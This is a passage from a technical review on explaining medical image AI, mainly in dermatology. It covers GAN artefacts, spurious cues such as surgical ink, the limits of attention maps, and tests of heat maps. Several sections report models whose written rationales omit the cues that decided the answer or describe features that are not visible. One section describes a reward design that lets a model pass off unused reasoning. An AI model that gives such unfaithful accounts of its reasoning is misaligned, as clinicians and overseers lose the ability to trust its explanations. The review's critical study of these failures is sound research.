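Entanglement comes partly from the training data. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) gives the example of a set of portraits with no long-haired men. The generator has to produce each combination of features about as often as it occurs in the data, so no part of the input space can produce long-haired men, and the directions for masculinity and hair length become curved. The paper's network, StyleGAN, first converts the random numbers into a second list that does not have to match the frequencies in the data, which removes much of the curvature.

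Scott and colleagues worked in this second, less entangled space. Three dermatologists rated generated plaques for redness and scaling, and the researchers computed the average difference between the severe and moderate plaques. Adding this "treatment" vector to a severe plaque made it look moderate, but in some images it also slightly changed the plaque's size. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between size and severity in the training photographs. In their clinical experience, treated plaques generally stay the same size at first. The distinction between size and severity matters for PASI because size counts toward the area score.

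### Appearances that disappear

A generator can omit a rare appearance altogether, a failure called mode dropping. The objective penalises this only weakly. Suppose 1% of the training photographs show psoriasis with pustules and the generator never produces this appearance. All other appearances are then only about 1% too common among the generated images. Even with a perfect discriminator, V would be −1.379 instead of −1.386. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) summarises theoretical work showing that a discriminator of limited size cannot in general detect such gaps.

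The training objective may not be the main cause of mode drop, though. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) reports almost no mode drop in GANs trained without randomness. But these GANs could overfit to their training images, which defeats the purpose of generating new ones.

The missing appearances are hard to notice because the remaining images look normal. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that a GAN trained on photographs of churches often left out people, cars and fences but still produced convincing scenes. The study used another network to label 336 kinds of object in real and generated images, then compared the totals. A dermatologist could do the same with skin features, but would find gaps only among the features someone had chosen to label.

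*The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) compared real and generated images by hand. Short, shaved hair appeared in 96 of 2,000 real images but in only 20 of 2,000 from one type of GAN, and dust, paper and written dates disappeared completely. Losing these details does no harm and may even help, but a rare clinical sign could disappear in the same way.

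Summary statistics can indicate that a GAN's images lack variety. One of the GANs that Lin and colleagues tested produced the most typical melanomas by one measure but had by far the worst score on another, which compares the full range of generated images with that of real ones. They concluded that its melanomas were plausible but not varied enough. Neither measure shows which kinds of melanoma were missing.

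### From a generated plaque to a wrong score

Suppose a GAN's training photographs contain few plaques that are very red but barely scaly, and the generator adds scale to every red plaque. Developers then train a severity model on the generated images. Because redness and scaling always rise together in them, the model can estimate scaling from colour alone and still match nearly every label.

Then the model scores a patient whose moisturiser has loosened the scale. In the earlier example of a PASI of 10.4, the trunk scored 3 for redness and 1 for scaling. If the model also gives scaling a 3, the trunk contributes 4.8 instead of 3.6 and the total becomes 11.6. The same mistake would raise another patient's total from 9.2 to 10.4, across the threshold for the drug.

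A scaling score of 3 is an ordinary value, and nothing in the output links it to the plaque's redness. If the software reports subscores, the dermatologist may see that the plaque is smooth and correct this one score, but will not learn that the model is likely to make the same error on the next smooth, red plaque. A heat map would mark the plaque whether the model relied on redness or scaling. Testing the model on more images from the same GAN would not expose the error, because they contain the same link between redness and scaling.

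This example is hypothetical, but Mikołajczyk and colleagues measured a similar effect with the dark frames around some dermoscopic images. Frames appeared in 251 of 1,000 real malignant lesions and 57 of 1,000 benign ones. In images from GANs trained separately on each class, the figures were 381 and 78. The ratio of malignant to benign frames rose only slightly, but the frames themselves changed. Those around benign lesions were almost invisible, while malignant lesions had large round frames or strong dark edges, so a conspicuous frame in a generated image always indicated malignancy.

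The researchers then added frames to 7,530 real test images. On average, a frame changed the diagnosis in 129 images for a classifier trained on real data and in 413 for one trained only on images from these GANs. The second classifier was also weaker overall, with an F1 score of 76% compared with 92%, which may explain part of the difference. Mixing real and generated training images gave inconsistent results. Adding 15,000 malignant images from the same type of GAN to the real training data reduced the number of changed diagnoses to 59, so generated images can also reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue.

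A generator may introduce a cue of its own. Lin and colleagues rejected one GAN because about 60% of the images they inspected from it had a prominent mesh or grid pattern. With a better GAN, they added 6,500 generated melanomas to about 20,000 real images, of which roughly 400 were melanomas. The classifier's AUC on real images rose from 0.925 to 0.945, though the test set had only 40 melanomas. AUC does not depend on the threshold for a diagnosis, but accuracy and F1 do. Together, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that the classifier trained only on real images found about 30 of the 40 melanomas, while the one trained with generated images found about 6 and raised almost no false alarms. One possible explanation, which Lin and colleagues did not test, is that the second classifier had learned to recognise traces of the generator, since more than nine in ten of its training melanomas were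 artificial.

### How much control developers have

Developers can separate two entangled features once they know about them. Shen and colleagues subtract from one direction the part that it shares with the other:

New direction = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

In the example with redness and scaling, this gives (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). A step in the new direction raises redness by 0.64 and leaves scaling unchanged. Scott and colleagues likewise used a second vector to counteract the change in plaque size. But their treatment vector still combines redness and scaling, and this kind of correction is possible only for a feature that someone has noticed and labelled.

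A conditional generator takes the desired features as input. Zhu, Ma and colleagues built one that uses separate scores for redness, scaling and thickness (*Objective assessment and virtual lesion simulation of psoriasis lesion severity*, 2026). They tested it by requesting plaques with various scores and measuring the results with their own scoring model. The average errors were 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the correlations between requested and measured scores were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72. The requested scores give useful control over the images, but a correlation of 0.72 means that the requested thickness accounts for only about half of the variation in the measured thickness.

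The test could also miss errors that the two models share, because the scoring model learned from the same 1,250 photographs as the generator, with labels assigned by a vision-language model. If those labels linked scaling to redness, both models could have learned the link and would agree with each other. Two dermatologists checked 100 of the labels and mostly agreed with them, but Zhu and colleagues have not yet shown the generated plaques to a panel of dermatologists. The reported errors also compare each requested score only with the measured score for the same sign, so they do not show whether scaling stays constant while redness rises. The researchers judged that by looking at the images.

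*S-SYNTH* (2024) avoids learned directions by computing images from a three-dimensional model of the skin, in which the developer sets every parameter. Redness and scaling would be linked only if the model's designers linked them, but the images can't show anything the designers left out.

### Diffusion models

By 2025, much of the work on under-represented skin tones had moved from GANs to diffusion models, which have no discriminator. *Class-N-Diff* (2025) describes a diffusion model that creates dermoscopic images by removing random noise in steps, guided by a class label. *DermDiff* (2025) reports 60,000 images from a diffusion model, with 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant lesions for each of three skin-tone groups. The melanoma and psoriasis studies from 2026 still use GANs. Lin and colleagues note that diffusion models train more stably but take longer to produce an image, and that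 researchers have not yet tested extensively whether they preserve fine dermoscopic detail.

Changing the method does not make the images easier to explain, because the coordinates of the starting noise also have no names, and the label controls only what the developers chose to label. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* calls the clinical validity of synthetic skin images "largely unverified".

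Newer generators can also produce images that don't match their instructions. The one in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) accepts the patient's age, sex and skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Its melanoma images looked highly realistic, but the skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI. This fault is visible in the images, but a developer who relied on the labels alone could test a classifier on skin that was too light and record the result under type VI.

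## Why transformers are hard to explain

Vision transformers compute numbers called attention weights, each of which describes one step of a long calculation. Developers can display these weights as a heat map without any extra method, which can make transformers seem easier to explain than convolutional networks. However, the map may not show which parts of the image mattered, because other steps in the calculation can reverse what a weight seems to mean. Many newer transformers also generate written reasons for their answers, but these may not describe how the model reached them.

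### From patches to an answer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. Its ViT-B/32 model uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 7 × 7 = 49 patches. Each patch contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, which the network converts into a list of 768 numbers, called a token, and combines with a learned code for the patch's position. The network also adds a fiftieth token, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. It computes the diagnosis or score from the final values of this token alone.

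Self-attention moves information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token, each of them a list of 64 numbers. One token's query and another's key determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. For all tokens together:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Output = A × V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query, here 64. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

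Suppose a model scores redness, and its class token draws on only three patches: a psoriasis plaque, healthy skin, and a wall lit by a warm lamp. For simplicity, each patch's value is a single number that counts towards the redness score.

| Patch | Query × key | Divided by √64 | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaque | 16 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Healthy skin | 8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
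| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.45 |

Each such set of queries, keys and values is called a head. ViT-B/32 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single prediction involves 144 attention maps. Each map has 50 × 50 weights, which makes 360,000 in total. The output of a layer's heads goes through a small network, which processes each token separately before the next layer begins.

A transformer can combine distant parts of an image in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to do this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others drew mainly on nearby patches.

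### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map of the example would mark the plaque most strongly, with a weight of 0.67. But the wall contributes more than twice as much to the redness score, because its value is much larger. A dermatologist who saw the map would conclude that the score came mainly from the plaque, although most of it came from the lamp. Values can also be negative, so a patch with a high weight can lower the score.

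The map also omits a path that bypasses attention. Each layer adds the output of its heads to what the token already contained:

New token = old token + attention output

If a token's existing content is large and the attention output added to it is small, the attention map describes only the small addition. The networks that process each token separately use similar bypasses. These networks can amplify or suppress what the attention heads have gathered, and attention maps don't show their effect.

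In later layers, attention weights don't reliably show even where information came from, because each token has gathered information from many other patches. By the last layer, a high weight on the token that started as the plaque no longer means that the information came from the plaque. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this in a small six-layer text model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's attention weight. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

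With 144 maps, developers also have to decide which to show. If they pick one that outlines the lesion neatly, they have selected it for looking plausible. *IViT* (2026), which describes a transformer for skin diseases, illustrates this risk. It presents attention concentrated on the core and edges of pigmented patches as evidence of built-in interpretability, but this shows only that the map highlights areas a dermatologist would look at. A sharply focused map also does not mean that the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the model answered correctly.

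### Attention rollout and gradient-weighted maps

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the original positions. For each layer they average the heads and mix in the bypass with equal weight, then multiply the layers together:

Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Here Aₗ is the average attention map of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for each token keeping its own content.

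In a model with two layers, for example, the plaque token might draw entirely on the wall in the first layer, so with the bypass it becomes half plaque and half wall. The wall token stays as it is. In the second layer, the class token gives the plaque token a weight of 0.8 and the wall token 0.2, which the bypass halves to 0.4 and 0.1. The plaque's share of the class token is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the wall's is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3. Rollout therefore ranks the wall above the plaque, even though the plaque has four times the wall's weight in the last attention map.

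In the verb experiment, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the maps with gradients in a second text model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, and there rollout's correlation was only 0.13. They advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. Rollout still ignores the values and the separate processing of each token, and it assumes that every bypass carries half of the content.

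Rollout also produces the same map for every class for a given image, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. If a model gives melanoma 55% and a harmless mole 45%, the map is the same for both, so it can't show why melanoma scored higher.

Gradient-weighted methods address this by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen score. In the example with three patches, the gradients are the values 0.3, 0 and 5, provided that later layers simply pass the sum on. The products are 0.20, 0 and 0.45, which are the correct contributions. Chefer and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They first pass the score backwards through all the layers to calculate a relevance R for each attention weight, and then compute for each layer:

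Āₗ = I + average over heads of max(0, gradient × R)

One method multiplies the layers together, as rollout does. Its result depends on the class and accounts for the value vectors and later layers. But like Grad-CAM, the method replaces negative products with zero, which hides evidence against a class, and it shows only locations.

Tests on medical images have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a gradient-weighted rollout gave more scattered maps than Grad-CAM for blood cells and breast ultrasound. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) compared attention maps with other methods on four kinds of medical image and concluded that the usefulness of attention maps depends on the context.

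Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared attention maps with the effect of hiding parts of the image. They covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer changed in MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model. In a faithful map, the patches with the most attention would be the ones that changed the answer most when covered. The correlation between attention and change was −0.26 for both raw attention and rollout, and −0.24 for gradient-weighted attention. On a second collection of X-rays, it was 0.06 for raw attention. This test has the usual limits of occlusion, so these figures don't prove that the maps are worthless, but a clinician could not have used the maps to find what the answer depended on.

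Their comparison with ordinary X-ray classifiers is less decisive. For one such classifier, Grad-CAM placed 21% of its heatmap's total intensity inside the area that radiologists marked, about the same as the best attention map for a fine-tuned MedGemma.

Attention can be informative in some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a general-purpose model with a component that uses attention to select image regions. Masking the selected regions reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, whereas masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Someone has to run such a test for each model, because attention maps look equally convincing whether or not the model relies on the regions they mark.

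### Pretraining on millions of images

Many recent skin models start from a foundation model. Yan, Yu and colleagues pretrained one such model, PanDerm, on more than 2 million images from 11 clinical institutions, without diagnostic labels (*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 2025). PanDerm learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, according to *DermINO* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). To fill in a missing piece of a plaque, a network has to pick up colour and texture, but also hair, shadows and the tint of the light. The task does not train it to separate the disease from the conditions in which the photograph was taken.

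DermLIP instead learned from skin images paired with text descriptions. In *Derm1M*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,029,761 of these pairs, then trained an image network and a text network to produce similar lists of numbers for each pair. The descriptions mention diseases and visible features, but some also include symptoms, medical history and skin tone, so the image network can learn to associate a photograph with things it doesn't show, such as itching. Almost half of the pairs come from YouTube videos. The developers matched frames to narration from about the same time, so a few descriptions probably concern something out of view.

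Pretraining makes errors harder to trace. To build a severity model, developers might add a small final stage to PanDerm and train it on a few hundred scored photographs. They can check those photographs for a link between redness and scaling, but nobody can check the 2 million pretraining images the same way, and outside developers may not have access to them. PanDerm often outperformed earlier models with only 10% of the labelled data, so much of what the finished model computes must come from pretraining. Its internal features still have no names, though researchers have begun to separate such features with sparse autoencoders, for example in the skin model DermFM-Zero.

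A model can also learn to rely on spurious cues during pretraining. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined a general-purpose model that received only a few example images of skin lesions in its prompt. The visual features linked to its predictions of malignancy included the blue and purple marks that dermatologists draw on skin before a biopsy.

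Pretraining on skin images also doesn't guarantee features that suit severity scores. Xu and colleagues tested how well models grade acne and melasma, which causes brown patches. PanDerm, which was pretrained on skin images, classified severity less accurately than DINOv2, which was pretrained on general images. They suspect that training a model to reconstruct images doesn't teach it the fine differences between grades. Their own model did best in this comparison.

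Vision-language models add another stage, a language model. An image network called the encoder converts the photograph into tokens, and the language model processes these together with the words of the question. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma and its encoder separately on clinical photographs. On the Fitzpatrick17k collection, the encoder alone chose the right diagnosis for 28.4% of images and the complete model for 16.7%. The encoder did better on all four collections they compared, by 10.3 percentage points on average. Useful information in the encoder therefore did not reach the answer, so even a perfect explanation of the encoder would not explain the diagnosis.

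### When a second model writes the rationale

Some developers use an image classifier to make the prediction and a language model to write an explanation. In *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026), a vision-language model receives a retinal photograph and the classifier's output, then writes a short rationale. The model is instructed to write a general note and label it "GENERIC" if it can't state any findings from the image.

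The label shows a clinician when the text lacks visual evidence, but it gives no information about the classifier. Suppose two classifiers both score the redness of a trunk as 3, one because of the plaques and the other because of a warm lamp. The language model receives the same photograph and score in both cases, so it has no basis for writing different rationales. If it writes that the plaques are bright red, it may describe the skin correctly, but it explains the second classifier's score incorrectly and the first's correctly only by coincidence.

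Developers can improve on this by giving the language model information from the computation. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses a language model to describe the results of a separate attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed. It then splits the text into single claims and checks each one. The text can then be faithful to the attribution, but any error in the attribution carries over into the text. The approach suits inputs that already have names, such as a blood test. For a photograph, an attribution method returns patches or pixels, and the language model's description of which feature of the patch mattered would be a guess.

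A severity score with subscores is a partial exception. A rationale that only restated the PASI arithmetic would be faithful, since the software performs this calculation, but it would not explain the subscores.

### When one model writes both reasoning and answer

When a chatbot reasons before it answers, each word it writes becomes an input for the words that follow, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the image tokens also remain available, and the model can use them to reach the answer directly. The written reasoning is faithful only if it reflects what the model computed from the image and the answer depends on that reasoning.

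Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DermoGPT*, trained a model to describe a lesion, reason from the description and then give a diagnosis. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the example chains, so DermoGPT learned to imitate reasoning that did not come from its own computation. A second round of training used this reward:

R = R_acc + S_hier + g × S_morph + R_fmt

R_acc rewards correct answers, and S_hier rewards a diagnosis for being close to the right one in a tree of diseases. S_morph measures how well the described features match the reference labels, g reduces the reward for that match when the diagnosis is far off, and R_fmt rewards the required format. A model could recognise psoriasis directly from the image, add "red, scaly, sharply bordered", and receive the full reward. No term tests whether a different description would have led to a different diagnosis. A strict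 concept bottleneck model computes its answer from the named features alone. DermoGPT still has the image, although its developers call the structured description a concept bottleneck.

Training on written reasoning may even weaken this dependence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of how persuasive images are, reports that such training made rationales better grounded in the image (from 61.5% to 79.3%), but the models' sensitivity to changes in the visual evidence behind the rationales fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

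Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes. They took the reasoning that two medical models had written about radiology images, changed one clinical detail, such as whether a finding was present, and had the model continue from the edited version as if it were its own. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers. The reasoning therefore often influenced the answer, but in more than a third of MedGemma's cases the answer did not change to match the edit. The least effective edits were swapping left and right for LLaVA-Med (17.2%) and changing density for MedGemma (38.5%). When the edit changed severity, the answer followed in 6 of 9 cases for LLaVA-Med and 6 of 12 for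 MedGemma, which is too few to say much about severity scores. The experiment requires control over the reasoning text the model continues from, so outsiders can't repeat it on most commercial chatbots.

This test doesn't establish whether the reasoning came from the image. Wang and colleagues covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma for a diagnosis. It still gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, and in one example they show, it justified the diagnosis with features that were not visible. When they told it to describe the lesion before deciding, it declined to diagnose 72% of the covered images, up from 12%. Its accuracy on uncovered images from Fitzpatrick17k rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

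But Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, found that models often answered medical image questions less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They suggest that an early mistake in perceiving the image carries over into later steps. Both results are consistent with the written reasoning affecting the answer, whether it makes the answer more or less accurate.

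Rationales can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) added misleading marks to simple images of coloured polygons. For 44 of 50 images, one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose the wrong answer suggested by the marks, and in 40 of those cases its reasoning never mentioned them. When the researchers also added a misleading written hint, the model gave the suggested wrong answer for 49 of 50 images. It mentioned at least one of the two cues far more often, but only 8 of those 49 explanations mentioned the marks. A rationale that names one influence may therefore omit another. These were not medical images, but a pen mark beside a mole could have the same effect.

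In a clinic, a model's rationale might mention only redness and scale when the referral note also influenced its answer. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five models on hospital consultations. GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 46.6% of cases where the referring clinician's note suggested a diagnosis, compared with 32.2% where the note suggested none. Cases with a suggested diagnosis may be easier, but the researchers also found that wrong or incomplete notes could mislead the models.

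Dermatologists also rated the reasoning of several open-weight models in this study. For LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, the ratings for factual accuracy were high whether or not the diagnosis was correct. A description of a red, scaly plaque, for example, can be accurate and still fit psoriasis, eczema and a fungal infection equally well. The ratings for specificity differed more. On the hospital cases, MedGemma's reasoning scored 4.1 to 4.3 for specificity when the diagnosis was right and 1.1 to 1.2 when it was wrong.

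## Experiments that test heat maps on skin images

Many skin studies that use heat maps do little to test whether the maps are faithful, or even plausible. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 2020 to 2023 that explained networks for dermoscopic images. Eighteen of them used the explanation only to show that the classifier focused on the lesion, and only nine quantified the quality of the explanations. The usual measure was overlap with the lesion's outline, which tests plausibility.

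### Hiding the marked pixels

A deletion test ranks the pixels of an image from hottest to coldest on the heat map. The researcher replaces the hottest pixels with something neutral, runs the model again and records how far the output falls, then does the same with the coldest pixels. Suppose a network gives a mole a melanoma probability of 0.90. If replacing the hottest 5% of pixels lowers this to 0.40, but replacing the coldest 5% lowers it only to 0.88, the difference of 0.48 is evidence that the map ranked the pixels well. An uninformative map would give an average difference of about zero. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, averages this difference over five steps between 1% and 20% of the pixels.

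As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Black patches on skin can look like pigment, so the mammography study fills each gap with values interpolated from the neighbouring pixels. This suits mammograms, where the median lesion covered only 1.3% of the breast. But a mole can fill half of a dermoscopic image, and interpolation would fill a gap inside it with pixels that still look like the mole. The output might then barely change even if the map was right. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, adds that the result depends on the size of the patches and on whether the researcher tracks the probability of the predicted diagnosis or of the correct one.

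Another version of the test removes the pixels that the heat map marks and retrains the network on the altered images. If those pixels held the important information, the new network should perform badly. Hooker and colleagues, whose work the MRI study summarises, found that several heat-map methods did little better than ranking pixels at random. However, the retrained network may learn from information that the original ignored, so this test provides weaker evidence about the model a clinic uses.

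Even a clear result from a deletion test shows only that the marked pixels affected the score. Hiding a psoriasis plaque removes its redness, thickness and scaling together, so the test cannot show which of them raised the score.

### Randomising the network

If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018, comparing maps of the same image before and after the replacement. They found that some methods produced much the same map both times, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts. Grad-CAM was among the methods that passed.

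A heat-map method can pass the weight-randomization test and still give an incomplete explanation. Grad-CAM's maps change with the weights, for example, but they leave out evidence against a diagnosis. A failure can also be ambiguous, because even random filters respond to strong edges. If the trained and randomized networks produce similar maps, the method may be ignoring the weights, or both networks may be responding to the same edge.

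This is a practical problem on dermoscopic images because a dark mole on pale skin stands out to almost any filter. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* includes a useful control for it. The study subtracts a heavily blurred copy of each image from a slightly blurred one to map small spots that stand out from their surroundings, with no classifier involved. If a similar filter, adjusted to the size of a mole, marked the same area as Grad-CAM, the heat map's position on the mole would be poor evidence of what the network had learned.

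A third technical test changes the image instead of the network. In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) added invisible noise to 3,000 dermoscopic training images and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The maps' average similarity was 0.758, where 1 means identical, and 24.8% of the images fell below the researchers' cut-off of 0.7. For these images, two photographs that look the same to a dermatologist could have noticeably different heat maps. The cut-off is a matter of choice, and a stable map can still be wrong, for instance if it marks the same ruler every time.

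### Overlap with what dermatologists mark

Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021), in *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, went further than the outline of the lesion. They used 1,963 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles with expert annotations of up to five features, such as streaks and pigment network, a grid of brown lines. Two networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, classified the images, and Grad-CAM produced a map for each prediction. The researchers kept only the part of each map above a threshold and compared it with the annotated area:

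Jaccard index = shared area / total area covered by either

If the map and the annotation each cover 100 pixels and share 24, the index is 24/176 = 0.14, which is close to what the study found. With the best of 11 thresholds, the average for all features together was 0.132 for VGG16 and 0.136 for ResNet-50. The lowest averages were for small white cysts, at 0.019 and 0.032. Outlining these features is hard even for networks trained specifically to do it, the best of which reached 0.307 in a 2018 competition.

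The maps may have been faithful despite the low overlap. The networks may have used colour or some other feature that nobody had annotated, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't follow thin lines. However, VGG16's maps had 24 × 24 cells and ResNet-50's only 8 × 8, and the finer grid did not help much.

Nunnari and colleagues also asked whether overlap could reveal a wrong diagnosis:

| Lesion | Network's diagnosis | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
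|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Correct | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| Melanoma | Wrong | 0.086 | 0.132 |
| Mole | Correct | 0.134 | 0.144 |
| Mole | Wrong | 0.143 | 0.127 |

For VGG16, overlap was clearly lower on misclassified melanomas, which are the melanomas the network missed. The researchers suggest that a doctor who is told a lesion is melanoma and sees a map in the wrong place might therefore suspect an error. But an error of that kind would be a false alarm, and false alarms belong among the misclassified moles, where VGG16's overlap was slightly higher than usual. ResNet-50, the more accurate network, showed no significant difference in overlap for either group. Overlap also varied so much between images (the standard deviation for VGG16's correctly classified melanomas was 0.108) that a difference of 0.05 would be little help with a single patient.

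Some developers nevertheless treat the overlap between heat and lesion as a measure of how far a network can be trusted. Ieracitano, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *TIxAI*, propose a "trustworthiness index", which is the average heat inside the lesion minus the average heat outside it. In their comparison of six networks, the two least accurate had low or negative values, so the index may identify a poor classifier. But a network that relied on a gel bubble lying on the mole would also score well. The researchers had removed images with pen marks, rulers and bubbles before training, so their experiment could not show whether the index would expose a network that relied on such objects.

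Researchers can test whether a classifier uses the lesion at all without a heat map. In the mammography study, they filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measured how much the score fell. They then did the same to as many as five areas of the same shape elsewhere and subtracted the average fall. A positive difference means that the classifier relies on the lesion more than on other tissue, but it does not show which property of the lesion matters.

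### Several methods on one image

If several methods described the same model accurately, their maps should look alike. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compared four methods on an Inception-v4 network that separated melanoma from benign lesions with an average AUC of 0.90. Besides Grad-CAM and LIME, they used Score-CAM, which weights the feature maps without gradients, and SHAP, which divides the output among the pixels by a rule from game theory. They compared the maps by eye on images that the network had classified correctly with high confidence, and found that the maps disagreed. In other examples, many maps marked colour patches, gel bubbles and rulers.

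When heat map methods disagree, the explanation a clinician sees depends on which method the developer installed. The disagreement does not show which map is wrong, or whether any is right, because the methods measure different things. For example, the median of Ieracitano and colleagues' index for the same classifier was positive with Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion but almost zero with SHAP, which scatters its values over individual pixels. The lower median with SHAP does not mean that the classifier was less trustworthy, since only the heat map method had changed.

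Agreement between methods does not prove that their heat maps are correct either. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) found that six methods largely agreed on which parts of a chihuahua mattered to the classification. They warn that the agreement came partly from their own ranking procedure, which put any part missing from an image last for every method.

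### Surgical ink

The best-known case of a spurious cue in dermatology is surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler and colleagues, tested a CNN trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The test set contained 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. The researchers also cropped the images to remove the marks.

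| Image | Melanomas found | False alarms among 107 moles | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network correctly classifies as benign. Ink more than tripled the false alarms, probably because doctors had marked many of the melanomas in the training images. Cropping reduced false alarms to below the number without ink, so something else around the moles may also have caused errors. However, cropping also makes the mole larger in the frame, which may have contributed to the drop.

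Simple heat maps, which showed the gradient at each pixel, also highlighted the ink. But the firm evidence came from photographing the same mole with and without the ink.

Later work found similar problems with other objects. According to an abstract in Physician's Weekly, Winkler's group superimposed different scale bars on dermoscopic images, and four of the bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network classifies every benign lesion as a melanoma. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model to insert single objects into images from three public collections. They found classifiers most sensitive to ink, rulers and patches.

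The problem may not be general, since Bolelli reports experiments on skin lesion classifiers that did not support the published claims of bias. Networks and datasets differ, so a hospital can't assume from these conflicting findings that its own software ignores ink.

### When the reader supplies the reason

The confirmation bias that Chanda and colleagues describe begins when a dermatologist finds a medically meaningful feature in the marked area and assumes that the model used it. How much should finding such a feature count? Suppose a network relies on a real sign of melanoma in 70% of its melanoma diagnoses and on a ruler mark in the other 30%. Suppose also that a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature in the marked area in 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, since many lesions have several such features and heat maps are coarse. Once the dermatologist has found one, the probability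 that the network relied on a real sign is

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.72

The search has raised the probability from 70% to 72%. It would rise to 91% if the dermatologist found a feature in only 20% of the ruler cases. Finding a feature is good evidence only if the dermatologist would usually not find one when the network used something else.

The problem is worse for psoriasis because plaques are nearly always red. A dermatologist who sees a red plaque in the area marked by the heat map learns almost nothing about how the model reached a redness score of 3.

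This argument shows why a heat map can mislead, but measuring how often that happens requires experiments with clinicians, such as the one by Chanda and colleagues. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues also warn of a "false sense of understanding", but they did not test clinicians.

### Alternatives to a single heat map

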